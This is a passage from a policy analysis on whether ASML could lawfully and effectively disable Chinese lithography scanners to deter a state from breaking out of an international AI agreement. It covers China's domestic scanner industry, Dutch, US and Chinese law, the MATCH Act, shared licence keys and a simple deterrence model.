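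A lock would be more effective if it created work that Chinese engineers haven't done. If it also erased the calibration data, they would have to realign a scanner from scratch, which is harder than realigning one after changing a single part. A lock that also disabled the scanner when it detected an unfamiliar laser or sensor would limit which spare parts China could use, and the supply of spares is where China is weakest.

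ASML probably knows more about China's abilities than has been published. Its engineers visit Chinese fabs and should be able to see which modules outsiders have replaced and how well the scanners work afterwards. Governments that wanted to rely on remote disablement could ask ASML for its service records before signing an agreement.

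## Whether the threat speeds up domestic toolmaking

China wouldn't need to unlock or repair ASML's scanners if it could make good enough ones itself. Some critics of export controls argue that threatening to cut China off makes it develop its own sooner. By the same argument, fabs and their government will develop substitutes sooner once they know a foreign company can disable their scanners remotely. If so, announcing the threat would weaken it, but a threat can deter a state only if the state knows about it.

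The Chinese government has wanted domestically made lithography scanners for more than twenty years, so China's current work on them is not evidence that a threat sped it up.

### From threat to substitute

A threat could speed up toolmaking in four ways, and each should leave a trace:

- Fabs that fear losing ASML commit to buying Chinese scanners, which gives toolmakers guaranteed demand. Orders and market shares should rise soon after the threat.
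- The government spends more on lithography. New funds and new state-owned companies should appear.
- Fabs agree to test machines that are worse than ASML's. Toolmakers need these trials because many faults show up only when a machine processes real wafers. Reports of trials should become more common.
- Engineers get permission to take ASML's scanners apart, because their fab no longer expects to need ASML's goodwill. Patents and unofficial repairs should increase.

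The fourth effect could also reverse if ASML actually left, because China might then have to use its best lithography engineers for maintenance, as CNAS argues.

### Twenty years of programmes

The toolmaker SMEE began in 2002 with a state contract to build a scanner that used 193 nm light without water. It fell well short, and the government tried again with a new programme in 2008, according to the AI Futures Project. In the early 2010s SMEE earned about $50 million from a simpler scanner, then discontinued it for lack of interest. It built a prototype 90 nm machine in 2011 but never achieved lasting sales.

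Later claims about SMEE were exaggerated. In late 2023 a shareholder announced that the company had a 28 nm scanner, then withdrew the statement. Two years later, a government contract that some people thought was for an advanced scanner was actually for a 110 nm machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026).

Chinese toolmakers lacked fabs willing to help them refine their machines, and this seems to have held them back more than any shortage of money. China has put an estimated $150 billion of public funding into chips since its big push began in 2014 and 2015, according to *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology judged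 that Chinese toolmakers probably had access to more funding than they could use efficiently. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate" a Chinese scanner.

Fabs became more interested in Chinese equipment after the US export controls of October 2022. CSIS puts Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market at 10 to 15 percent before the controls, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives a lower figure for 2025, 23.2 percent, up from 8 percent in 2021, probably because it defines the market differently.

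Very little of that rise was in lithography. CSET compared shares of the world market in 2019 and 2024, using revenue that companies reported to TechInsights. Chinese companies gained eight percentage points in machines that polish wafers flat, six in etching and cleaning, six in deposition, and almost none in lithography. SMEE had 4 percent of the market for i-line scanners, an old type that prints simple chips. CSET warns that market shares lag behind innovation and shouldn't be used to judge what a company can do.

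These figures fit the backfire argument quite well. American companies dominate polishing, etching and deposition, and withdrew from China's advanced fabs in 2022. China's share of polishing machines rose from 1.5 percent that year to almost 11 percent in 2023. YMTC bought about half its equipment from American suppliers before the controls and now plans fabs with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). By contrast, ASML continued to sell scanners to China, and Chinese scanner makers made no gains.

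But scanners are also the hardest of these machines to make. Chinese companies might have gained little in lithography by 2024 even if ASML had left in 2022, so the market shares are consistent with both explanations.

### The scanners reported in July 2026

On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* cited two people familiar with the work in reporting that a state-backed Shanghai company had begun making immersion scanners. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. A single source identified it to Reuters as Shanghai Aishengna. The Straits Times, which carried the Reuters story, adds that two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion. Aishengna took in engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, whose scanner SMIC had been testing since 2025.

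Reports differ on whether any of the scanners have reached customers. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered its first five. Reuters had said delivery was planned for later in the year, and TrendForce (2026) relayed a report that delays at Chinese suppliers had slowed production. Some machines may well be in trials, but it is too early to assume that five are working.

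Nobody has published these machines' overlay, speed or chip yield. Reuters' source said they need more testing. TrendForce relays a Financial Times report that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's 28 nm scanner by using multipatterning to make 7 nm-class chips, but a fab can print a few good chips on a machine that is unfit for daily production. Liu (2026), in *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, quotes the technology consultant Paul Triolo, who thinks it is very difficult to keep such a complex machine running around the clock for a year.

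Analysts at UBS expect China to produce immersion scanners in volume within two to five years. A month before the July reports, the AI Futures Project forecast that the first large-scale commercial use of Chinese scanners for 7 nm chips would come between 2032 and 2038, with 2035 as the midpoint. Both forecasts could be right, since a company can make many scanners that aren't good enough for 7 nm.

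The AI Futures Project estimates China's progress partly by matching a Chinese machine to an old ASML one and assuming that China will advance at ASML's pace. It judges Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to be about as good as ASML's machines of 2007. ASML reached the NXT:1980Di eight years after that, and TSMC started commercial 7 nm production after 11, so China would reach the same points in 2033 and 2036. These dates depend heavily on the comparison. If China in 2026 is instead level with the ASML of 2004, as UBS thinks, they become 2037 and 2040. China might also move faster than ASML did, because it knows which approaches worked and can hire people who have used them.

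Chinese fabs that switch to Chinese-made scanners will still depend on foreign suppliers, at least at first. Aishengna reportedly still buys some critical components from Japan. A scanner also works alongside a track, a machine that coats the wafer with light-sensitive chemicals and develops the pattern afterwards. Tokyo Electron had 89 percent of the world market for tracks in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware, and Chinese companies supply less than 1 percent of the coatings for immersion lithography. A Japanese embargo could therefore hinder even a fab that had replaced every ASML scanner.

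### Planned output and the imported fleet

If Aishengna meets its targets, it will have made 25 scanners by the end of 2027, about 7 percent of the 343 that Brown and Khan count among China's imports. The 20 planned for 2027 are less than a quarter of the number of NXT:1980i machines they estimate China imported in 2025.

The table shows the total under two assumptions about what happens after 2027. Neither is a forecast.

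| End of year | Total if output stays at 20 a year | Total if output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25 | 25 |
| 2028 | 45 | 65 |
| 2029 | 65 | 145 |
| 2030 | 85 | 305 |
| 2031 | 105 | 625 |

If China made 20 scanners a year, it would take until about 2043 to match the number it has imported. If output doubled every year, China would match that number in 2031. But it would have to make 160 scanners in 2030, more than the 131 immersion scanners ASML sold worldwide in 2025.

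A breakout doesn't require matching the imported fleet, though. If Aishengna's machines were a tenth as productive at 7 nm as Brown and Khan think an NXT:1980i could be, 25 of them would support 250,000 AI chips a year. They could also take over 28 nm work so that the state could use more of its ASML scanners for AI. This would help only while those scanners still ran, so it would help against a slow loss of service but not against a successful shut-off.

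So far, Chinese companies have responded to the risk of losing ASML mostly by buying more from it, as with the three-year stockpile that IO+ attributes to CXMT and YMTC. Stockpiling is quicker than developing a scanner and gives a fab much better machines. It also reduces demand for Chinese scanners, at least for a while, so a threat could delay the substitutes it is supposed to encourage. Stockpiling still helps a state planning a breakout, which would begin with more scanners and spare parts.

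Quarterly sales are a poor guide to how far China has replaced imported tools with domestic ones. China's share of ASML's system sales fell to 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and TrendForce partly attributed the decline to Beijing's push for self-sufficiency. The share rose to 23 percent the next quarter.

### Who expects a ban to backfire

Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, argued in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of rival scanners. The Vanguard USA quotes him as saying that limits on immersion technology "might slow down China" but wouldn't stop it, though slowing China is most of what a ban's supporters want. Dassen has a large stake in the argument, because ASML expects about €9 billion of revenue from China in 2026, and he has warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent.

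Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center, has no such obvious commercial interest. Sterling quotes her in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* as saying that US export controls "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography". She added that Chinese companies already doubt they can rely on Dutch technology in the long run. A fab would normally reject a scanner that made each chip more expensive, but it might accept one if Washington could later cut off service to the alternative.

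@lithos_graphein makes a more specific version of the argument, warning that a Chinese toolmaker could take over ASML's servicing work. The toolmaker would gain paying customers and hundreds of scanners to learn from, which is more than SMEE ever had. Because the engineer writes under a pseudonym, it is hard to check whether they have a financial interest.

CSIS makes the broadest claim, that the controls' main effect has been to speed up the adoption of Chinese equipment. It argues that the fear of losing foreign tools persuaded Chinese fabs to buy local ones, which decades of industrial policy had failed to do. One of the three authors, Thomas Howell, is a semiconductor trade lawyer who may have clients affected by the controls. The authors also attribute some changes to the controls too readily. They write that China's chip output fell by 9.8 percent in 2022 after the controls began, but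 the main US rules came only in October, too late to explain most of a full year's decline.

### Why others would deny China the machines anyway

Supporters of tighter controls reply that Beijing is pursuing self-sufficiency whatever other governments do. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee and a sponsor of the MATCH Act, said that Beijing will "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market, according to IO+. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the MATCH Act, calls DUV lithography the most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole*, by Fedasiuk and Torres, recommends that governments presume against any lithography export to China and restrict ASML's servicing there.

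SMEE's long history supports Moolenaar's point about Beijing's intentions, but intentions weren't enough. The government wanted Chinese scanners in 2002, but fabs still didn't want to use them twenty years later. A threat can therefore speed up toolmaking without changing the government's aims, by changing what fabs are willing to buy and test. TrendForce relays a claim that Chinese fabs now often finish validating a local tool within about a year, faster than for a foreign one. That would help toolmakers, although it may apply mainly to machines simpler than scanners.

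CSET's work helps explain why both camps find evidence for their view. In an earlier report that argued for tighter controls, CSET identified five things that help Chinese toolmakers catch up, including foreign components, foreign machines to take apart, and fabs willing to cooperate. Export controls reduce access to the first two but, according to CSET's later study of market shares, encourage fabs to develop tools with Chinese suppliers. The net effect depends on which shortage matters most. Makers of etching machines seem to have mainly lacked customers, while scanner makers may mainly lack components, since Yuliangsheng reportedly uses Zeiss lenses and Beijing RSLaser's prototype light source is aimed at 90 nm and 65 nm machines. If so, denial would slow Chinese lithography more than it slowed Chinese etching.

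Denial could also delay a breakout by reducing existing production. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* predicts that an abrupt loss of ASML's scanners or servicing would reduce output at CXMT and YMTC. It treats this as a drawback because of the global memory chip shortage, but a government trying to stop a breakout would welcome the lower output.

### Whether the shut-off reports had any effect

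Almost all this evidence concerns export bans and threats to end servicing. To tell whether a kill switch speeds up toolmaking, we would need to know how fast China would have developed its own tools without the 2024 reports of a kill switch, and the order of events makes that very difficult.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands blocks ASML's first EUV sale to China |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts support for advanced Chinese fabs |
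| March 2023 | The Netherlands announces controls on the most advanced immersion scanners |
| August 2023 | Two state-owned shareholders establish Aishengna |
| April 2024 | Washington is publicly pressing the Dutch to stop servicing some scanners in China |
| May 2024 | Bloomberg reports that ASML can shut off EUV scanners remotely |
| September 2025 | The Financial Times reports that SMIC is testing Yuliangsheng's scanner |
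| April 2026 | US lawmakers introduce the MATCH Act |
| July 2026 | The Information reports production of Chinese immersion scanners |

Aishengna was nine months old when the shut-off story appeared, so the story can't explain its founding. The Dutch announcement of export limits, covered in Bloomberg's *China Faces More Limits on Chip-Export Gear From Netherlands* (2023), came five months before the company was founded. The shut-off story could have led the government to give Aishengna more money or press fabs to test its scanners. But the campaign against servicing could have had the same effects, and it was already public, as Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) shows. That campaign threatened scanners China had, while the reported kill switch applied only to EUV machines, which China didn't have.

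Chinese state media don't appear to give remote shut-off as a reason for building domestic tools. China Daily (2026) describes the rise of Chinese toolmakers as a response to US-led export controls. *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency* (Ma, 2026), also from China Daily, adds the possibility of more restrictions on chipmaking equipment. This supports the idea that a threat can have an effect before anyone carries it out, though the threat here is an export ban rather than remote shut-off. Global Times, reporting Dassen's comments, also discusses US restrictions. These articles are written in English for foreign readers, and the outlets have an interest in portraying the controls as futile. Chinese engineers and officials may discuss remote shut-off among themselves, and Beijing would have reason not to publicize such a weakness.

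A kill switch would probably give fabs less reason to buy Chinese scanners than a sales ban does. A fab that can't buy from ASML has to use a Chinese scanner or do without, whereas a fab worried about a switch can still buy the better machine. Suppose a Chinese scanner processes half as many good wafers as ASML's, and the fab sees a 2 percent chance each year that someone will shut the ASML machine off for good. Over ten years, the fab would expect a shut-off to take about 10 percent of the ASML machine's potential output, while buying the Chinese scanner would mean giving up 50 percent, so on output alone it would choose ASML. Its government might still order it to buy Chinese, because a shut-off would stop every ASML scanner in the country at once.

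The harm from advertising the switch also depends on when governments need it. Suppose Chinese scanners would otherwise become good enough for a breakout in 2035, but openly fitting a switch to ASML's machines in 2027 brings that date forward to 2033. The switch would be useful for six years instead of eight. That loss would be modest if governments mainly feared a breakout in the next few years, but serious if they wanted the agreement to last for decades.

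An AI agreement could try to cover Chinese scanners too, by having inspectors count them as they leave Aishengna's factory and by requiring a licence lock on each one. But a lock is useful only if a state leaving the agreement cannot get the keys, and a state-owned company in Shanghai would hand them over to the Chinese government. Another party to the agreement would therefore have to hold the keys, and China would have to accept foreign control over machines it had built to avoid such control.

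## Who could lawfully order disablement

ASML may be able to stop a customer's scanner, but without legal authority it would be damaging someone else's machine. Under an AI agreement, somebody would have to determine that a state had withdrawn, a government would have to order the vendor to disable the machines, the vendor's staff would have to comply, and somebody would have to pay for the resulting losses. The Dutch and US governments already have broad powers to stop ASML from supplying new machines, parts and software, but neither seems to have a clear power to make it disable a machine a customer already owns.

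### Finding that a state has withdrawn

A breakout is easy to establish if a state gives formal notice that it is leaving the agreement. But a state that wanted more time might deny violating it, or expel inspectors over an unrelated quarrel. The other parties would then need a way to decide whether a breakout had begun.

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires the consensus of the executive council for transfers of chipmaking tools. If disablement required the same consensus, the state that was breaking out could veto it. The UN Security Council has the same problem, since China, Russia and the United States each have a veto. An agreement could exclude the accused state from the vote. It could also list events that count as withdrawal without any vote, such as barring inspectors from a declared fab for more than a week.

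With an expiring licence, a state's scanners would stop unless somebody renewed their keys, so the parties would have to agree regularly that the state was complying. A veto would then shut fabs down rather than keep them running. China would worry that Washington could stop Chinese fabs by inventing a dispute, and if the terms were mutual, Washington would worry that China could do the same to fabs in Arizona.

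### What Dutch law allows

The Netherlands controls ASML's exports under the EU's dual-use regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses, and under a national regulation on advanced chipmaking equipment that took effect in September 2023. A year later, the Dutch government extended its licensing requirement to ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i machines. It can refuse a licence for any listed machine, part, software or technical information. Sending listed software electronically counts as exporting it, so an update sent from the Netherlands may need a licence, as shipped parts would.

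The rules are looser for engineers' work. The EU regulation calls this technical assistance, and requires authorisation mainly when the equipment might help make weapons of mass destruction or serve a military purpose in a country under an arms embargo. An engineer who cleans an immersion hood in a commercial fab, without supplying any listed part or information, may not need a licence. This partly supports the view of ChinaTalk's engineer that Dutch licences covered only physical goods. The Dutch government could probably close much of the gap with new national rules, but controlling local engineers who work for ASML's Chinese subsidiary would be harder.

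Refusing a licence doesn't stop a scanner that is already running. The government can attach conditions to export licences, so it could perhaps require an expiring key on scanners that ASML hasn't shipped yet. For the scanners already in China, it would need a different power.

The Sanctions Act 1977 might give the Dutch government the power to order disablement. It lets the government make rules on goods, services and communications to carry out international agreements on peace and security, and an AI agreement might qualify. But governments use sanctions law mostly to forbid dealings with particular parties. An order to disable a customer's machines remotely would be a new use of the act, and ASML or the customer could challenge it in court.

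### The Nexperia intervention

The Dutch government used emergency powers over a chip company in 2025. On 30 September, the economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law, against Nexperia, a Nijmegen chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. He feared that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production out of Europe. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions but allowed production to continue. Within days, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator.

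China retaliated on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. Nexperia packaged about 70 percent of its chips in China, and carmakers in several countries soon warned that their production lines might stop. China began to allow exports again in November, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it. The separate court case continued, and in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into the company and left Zhang suspended.

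The case shows that a Dutch minister can act quickly, but it is a poor precedent for disabling scanners. The Goods Availability Act is meant to keep essential goods available in an emergency, which is close to the opposite of stopping a factory. Karremans's order also went to a company in the Netherlands and didn't tell it to interfere with anyone else's property.

China's response is more relevant, because Beijing would have much more reason to retaliate if ASML stopped China's most important fabs. If the Dutch government had reversed a shut-off order after 50 days and the scanners had restarted normally, a breakout state would have lost less than two months of production.

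### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

The US government claims authority over many foreign products through the Foreign Direct Product Rule. The rule can cover a foreign-made machine if the manufacturer used certain American technology or software to make it, or made it in a plant that depends on them. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that all the relevant tools, including ASML's, rely on some American technology. If ASML serviced machines in violation of the rule, Washington could in theory fine it, seize its assets and cut it off from American technology. The cutoff would be the most serious penalty, because ASML gets its light sources from Cymer in California.

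American export law can also restrict machines that a customer already has. General Prohibition 10 forbids people to use or service an item if they know that someone has violated the export rules in connection with it. A Chinese fab could therefore be breaking American law by running a scanner, though that wouldn't deter a state in the middle of a breakout. The provision bars ASML from servicing the scanner but doesn't require ASML to switch it off.

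The International Emergency Economic Powers Act comes closer to authorizing disablement. In a declared emergency, it allows the president to "direct and compel" certain dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A lawyer could argue that this lets the president order Cymer to disable its lasers in Chinese scanners. That would be a bold reading, and even if it succeeded, Cymer might need ASML's help to reach the lasers.

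### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would use the American claim over foreign tools to set a deadline for allies. The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced on 2 April, gives them 150 days to match American controls, which officials could extend once by up to 90 days. If the allies didn't comply, the US government would have to impose the controls itself. Companies would need a licence for all servicing at covered Chinese fabs, and officials would follow a policy of refusing it. The companion Senate bill also has a policy of denial.

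The House Foreign Affairs Committee then worked from a narrower text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The committee adopted one further amendment by voice vote, then approved the text 36 to 8 on 22 April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

| | Bill as introduced | Committee's substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
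| Servicing at covered fabs | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
| Immersion scanners | Named, whatever their overlay | Apparently covered through categories on the US control list |
| Huawei and Hua Hong | Named in the definition of a covered fab | Not named, but any of their fabs making advanced chips would count |
| Expiry of the act | Five years | Five years |

The substitute isn't entirely clear about how officials should decide applications for servicing licences. The operative clause requires a licence but sets no standard for granting one. A later clause requires officials to certify that they review servicing licences "under the same standard", which might refer to the presumption of denial that applies to exports.

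Both texts define servicing to include remote work, calibration and updates to software or firmware. Refusing a licence would therefore block most of what a vendor can do for a scanner remotely. It could also block disablement, because an update that installed a lock or reduced a scanner's accuracy would arguably count as servicing, and ASML would need American permission to send it.

The longer deadline gives Chinese fabs more time to stockpile, a risk that both texts acknowledge. If the fabs kept importing NXT:1980i scanners at the 2025 rate that Brown and Khan estimate, they would receive about 37 more in 150 days and 59 in 240.

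Congress was close to passing some version of the bill in December 2026. In June, its House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, had proposed attaching it to the annual defence bill (US House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). By November the Senate's defence bill contained it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had given technical advice on Baumgartner's bill but hadn't endorsed it. American Compass, a conservative think tank, described the Senate's version as stronger than the House committee's.

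In early December, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed agreed to include it in the final defence package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites anonymous sources who said negotiators had softened the provisions on servicing. Companies would need American permission to service restricted tools but wouldn't be banned from doing so. Congress hadn't yet published the final text or passed the package. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, allies would have eight months to comply, which matches the 240 days in the House committee's substitute. The servicing provisions and the deadline both suggest that the final version owes more to the substitute than to the original bills.

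For an AI agreement, a licence requirement is probably better than a ban. Under a ban, China would lose ASML's engineers whether or not it complied with the agreement, so it would lose no further servicing by withdrawing. With licences, officials could approve servicing while China complied and refuse it on the day China withdrew. The act lasts only five years, though, and would have to be renewed to support a longer agreement.

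### Why the Dutch government refuses

The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act because it thinks each country should decide its own export policy. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant*, 2026). Prime minister Rob Jetten and trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma lobbied against the bill in Washington. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that his government was focused on stopping the bill, according to Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026).

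The government also prefers to judge licences case by case and to coordinate controls voluntarily with other countries, IO+ reports. Sales to China matter too, since ASML expects them to account for about 20 percent of its total in 2026. European politicians say that the United States wants to restrict Dutch machines while allowing some American companies to sell AI chips to China. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, points out that Europe's main security problem is Russia, so European governments may see less reason to make sacrifices over China.

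Few of these objections rule out disablement under an AI agreement. The Dutch mainly object to Washington giving orders to a Dutch company. They might accept a duty they had negotiated themselves, especially if China had accepted it too. But the dispute suggests that Washington couldn't count on Dutch help in a crisis unless the Dutch had agreed beforehand.

### Opposing orders from Beijing

A company that obeys a Dutch or American order could be breaking Chinese law. China's 2021 Blocking Rules let its commerce ministry forbid compliance with foreign laws that it considers improper, and a Chinese company that suffers losses can sue whoever complied. IO+ also reports that Beijing issued decrees in 2026 under which it can impose severe penalties on a foreign firm for backing out of a contract because of another country's sanctions. ASML could face these penalties for withdrawing service, even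 if it was never asked to shut off a scanner.

ASML hasn't published its contracts with Chinese fabs, but such contracts often excuse a seller when export law prevents delivery. ASML might therefore have a good defence if it couldn't get a licence for a spare laser. Its defence would be much weaker if it had stopped a working machine. Dutch, American and Chinese law all make it a crime to disable a computer system deliberately and without authority. A valid Dutch order would probably protect ASML's staff in the Netherlands, but a Chinese court would be unlikely to accept it.

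If a court made ASML pay for the roughly 270 NXT:1980i scanners in China, which cost about $73 million each, the company could owe nearly $20 billion, or about half its 2025 revenue. Compensation for the chips that the fabs had failed to make could add to that. ASML would also lose business. Estimates of its servicing revenue in China usually run from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, but Dassen warned of a 14 to 15 percent fall in total revenue, which would exceed €4.5 billion. The larger figure presumably includes new machines that customers wouldn't buy without service.

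ASML's staff in China would also be at risk. Chinese courts can bar people from leaving the country while a civil case is open, and the police could treat a shut-off as sabotage. ASML would want to bring its foreign engineers home before it sent the command. But their sudden departure would warn the fabs to disconnect the scanners, and local employees couldn't easily leave.

Some of those employees might go to work for Shanghai Aishengna, which @lithos_graphein expects to take over the scanners if ASML stops servicing them, according to Hindustan Times. A Dutch or American order could do little to prevent this.

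### What an agreement would have to add

Export law mostly works by refusing permission for a future act, such as selling a machine or delivering a part. Shutting off a machine that the customer already has is a different act in law, even if it has the same effect on the factory.

An expiring licence would narrow this difference, because the vendor would stop the scanner by not sending the next key. The US rule on software keys already lets a government refuse that key, whereas a shut-off command has no comparable support in existing law. This is a legal reason to prefer expiring licences, in addition to the technical one.

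| Step | What exists now | What an agreement would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Finding that a state has withdrawn | Each government decides for itself | A shared test that the accused state can't veto |
| Ordering the vendor to act | Dutch and US powers to refuse future supply | A Dutch legal duty to withhold keys or disable installed scanners |
| Carrying out the order | ASML's staff, exposed to lawsuits and prosecution | Legal protection for them, and a way to act from outside the withdrawing state |
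| Paying for the consequences | Probably ASML | A guarantee from governments, and repayment for mistaken shut-offs |

The second row could come from the agreement itself. Under the Dutch constitution, treaty provisions that bind everyone take priority over conflicting Dutch laws, so a precisely worded treaty could place a duty directly on ASML. An ordinary Dutch statute would be safer, because it could also set out who gives the order, how quickly ASML must act and whether a judge must approve the order first. The European Commission might also want a role, since trade policy is mainly an EU responsibility.

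Advance consent from China and its fabs would reduce the legal problems. China could agree in the treaty to let other parties disable its declared scanners if it withdrew, and each fab could accept the same condition in its contract with ASML. The treaty clause would have to remain in force after withdrawal, or China could cancel its consent by leaving. Chinese courts might still ignore this consent, and ASML could lose its property in China. But if the contracts sent disputes to arbitrators in a neutral country, a fab would find it much harder to win damages and collect them from ASML outside China.

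A guarantee would cost the other governments nothing unless ASML had to act. Without one, ASML's directors would have good reason to delay, ask for a court ruling or look for faults in the order. A few weeks' delay would matter greatly if the fabs were already full of AI chips.

### If the United States or an ally withdraws

These arrangements would be hardest to enforce if the withdrawing state were the United States. Its fabs are technically more vulnerable than China's, but the American government has more ways to stop ASML from acting. It could forbid Cymer to cooperate, seize ASML's American factories and prosecute ASML executives in the United States. It could also withhold Cymer's light sources from new scanners, which would hurt ASML's customers everywhere.

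ASML would then have a Dutch order to disable scanners in the United States and an American order to keep them running. The Netherlands also relies on the United States for its defence. Dutch ministers lobbied Washington for months over lost sales, and they might hesitate much longer before closing Intel's fabs. China would know this, so it would probably see the arrangement as one-sided even if the written terms were identical for both countries.

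The Netherlands could still refuse to supply parts to the United States. Europe allows most exports of dual-use goods to the United States under a general authorisation, so the EU and the Dutch government would first have to suspend that authorisation and deal with any other permission that covered ASML's parts. The EU also has a blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain American laws. If the EU extended it to an American order against disablement, ASML would have a clear duty under European law not to comply with the order, though it would still face penalties in America.

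Other allies have less power over ASML:

- Taiwan and South Korea have leading fabs but no scanner maker, so they could do little to stop ASML from obeying a Dutch order. Their main defence would be the harm to everyone who buys their chips.
- Japan has Nikon, Canon, Tokyo Electron and most of the world's advanced light-sensitive coatings. It could answer a shut-off by cutting off supplies that other countries' fabs need.
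- Germany could stop Zeiss from supplying lenses and mirrors, which would prevent ASML from building new scanners but wouldn't protect scanners already in German fabs.
- The Netherlands could leave the agreement itself and forbid ASML to disable anyone's scanners.

An agreement could rely less on one government by dividing control of the licence keys. For example, five states could each hold part of the authority, and a renewal could need approval from any three. A withdrawing state with one loyal ally would have only two approvals and couldn't renew its own licences. No single state could close another's fabs either, since blocking a renewal would take three refusals.

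This would work only if ASML couldn't bypass the licence check by signing new software that ignored it. The states would therefore have to control the private key used to sign that software in the same way, and keep every copy of the key where no single government could seize it. ASML would need their approval even for ordinary updates to the licensing software, which would slow its work and might leave faults in customers' scanners for longer.

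## Whether the threat would deter a state from leaving

Even if a treaty gave the Dutch government full power to disable China's scanners, China might still leave. The threat would deter Beijing only if it believed both that ASML could stop the machines and that someone would order ASML to do so. That belief could deter Beijing even if ASML had no way to disable the scanners, whereas a working switch that Beijing had never heard of would not.

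In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that deterrence depends on intentions, though military planners usually study what an enemy is able to do. He thought the hardest part was communicating one's own intentions, since governments sometimes bluff, and sometimes mean a threat when they make it but later change their minds.

### A condition for leaving

Suppose a state compares what it expects to gain by leaving with what it gains by staying. It leaves if:

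V(1 − pL) − K > S

V is the value of a successful breakout, and p is the chance that the other parties order disablement and it works. L is the share of V that successful disablement would remove. K stands for other penalties, such as sanctions, and S is the value of staying in the agreement. All five are the state's own estimates, so a threat that would fail can still deter it, and a threat that would succeed may not.

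Rearranging the formula gives the least that disablement has to achieve to deter the state:

pL ≥ 1 − (K + S)/V

Suppose V is 100, S is 60 and K is 10. Then pL has to be at least 0.3 to deter the state. If the state thinks disablement has a 40 percent chance of working and would remove half the value of a breakout, pL is only 0.2. Leaving is then worth 100 × 0.8 − 10 = 70, which is more than the 60 from staying, so the state leaves. With L at 0.5, p would have to be at least 0.6 to deter it. If L were below 0.3, even certain disablement wouldn't be enough.

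Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so it is worth varying them.

| Assumptions | pL needed | Do p = 0.4 and L = 0.5 deter? |
|---|---|---|
| V = 100, S = 60, K = 10 | 0.30 | No |
| Heavier sanctions (K = 30) | 0.10 | Yes |
| A more attractive agreement (S = 80) | 0.10 | Yes |
| A less attractive agreement (S = 40) | 0.50 | No |
| A less valuable breakout (V = 80) | 0.13 | Yes |
| A more valuable breakout (V = 200) | 0.65 | No |

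Making the agreement more attractive can therefore deter a state from leaving as much as a better switch can. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article about deterring an invasion of Taiwan, defines the "cost of restraint" as what a state loses by tolerating the status quo, and describes it as a neglected part of deterrence. If a state in an AI agreement suspected its rivals of cheating, its cost of restraint would rise and S would fall.

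The last row of the table is the most worrying. If a government believed that a few million AI chips would let it dominate the world, V would be so large that pL would have to be close to 1 to deter it, and no realistic threat to its scanners would achieve that.

The formula also shows how denial differs from punishment, a distinction that the political scientist Snyder (1961) helped to develop in *Deterrence and Defense*. Denial takes away a share of the prize, V, so it takes away more when V is larger, whereas punishment subtracts a fixed amount, K. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao 2019) finds that punishment harms an aggressor in proportion to the resources the defender puts into it, while denial affects the chance of success disproportionately. Disabling scanners has this kind of disproportionate effect. If ten scanners are enough to make a million AI chips a year,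 disabling the first 240 of China's 270 NXT:1980i machines barely affects a state that wants a million chips, but disabling the last ten ruins its plan.

Losing ordinary chips adds some punishment. Suppose this lowers the state's payoff by another 25 if disablement works. At p = 0.4, the expected loss is 10, which reduces the value of leaving from 70 to 60, just enough to keep the state in the agreement.

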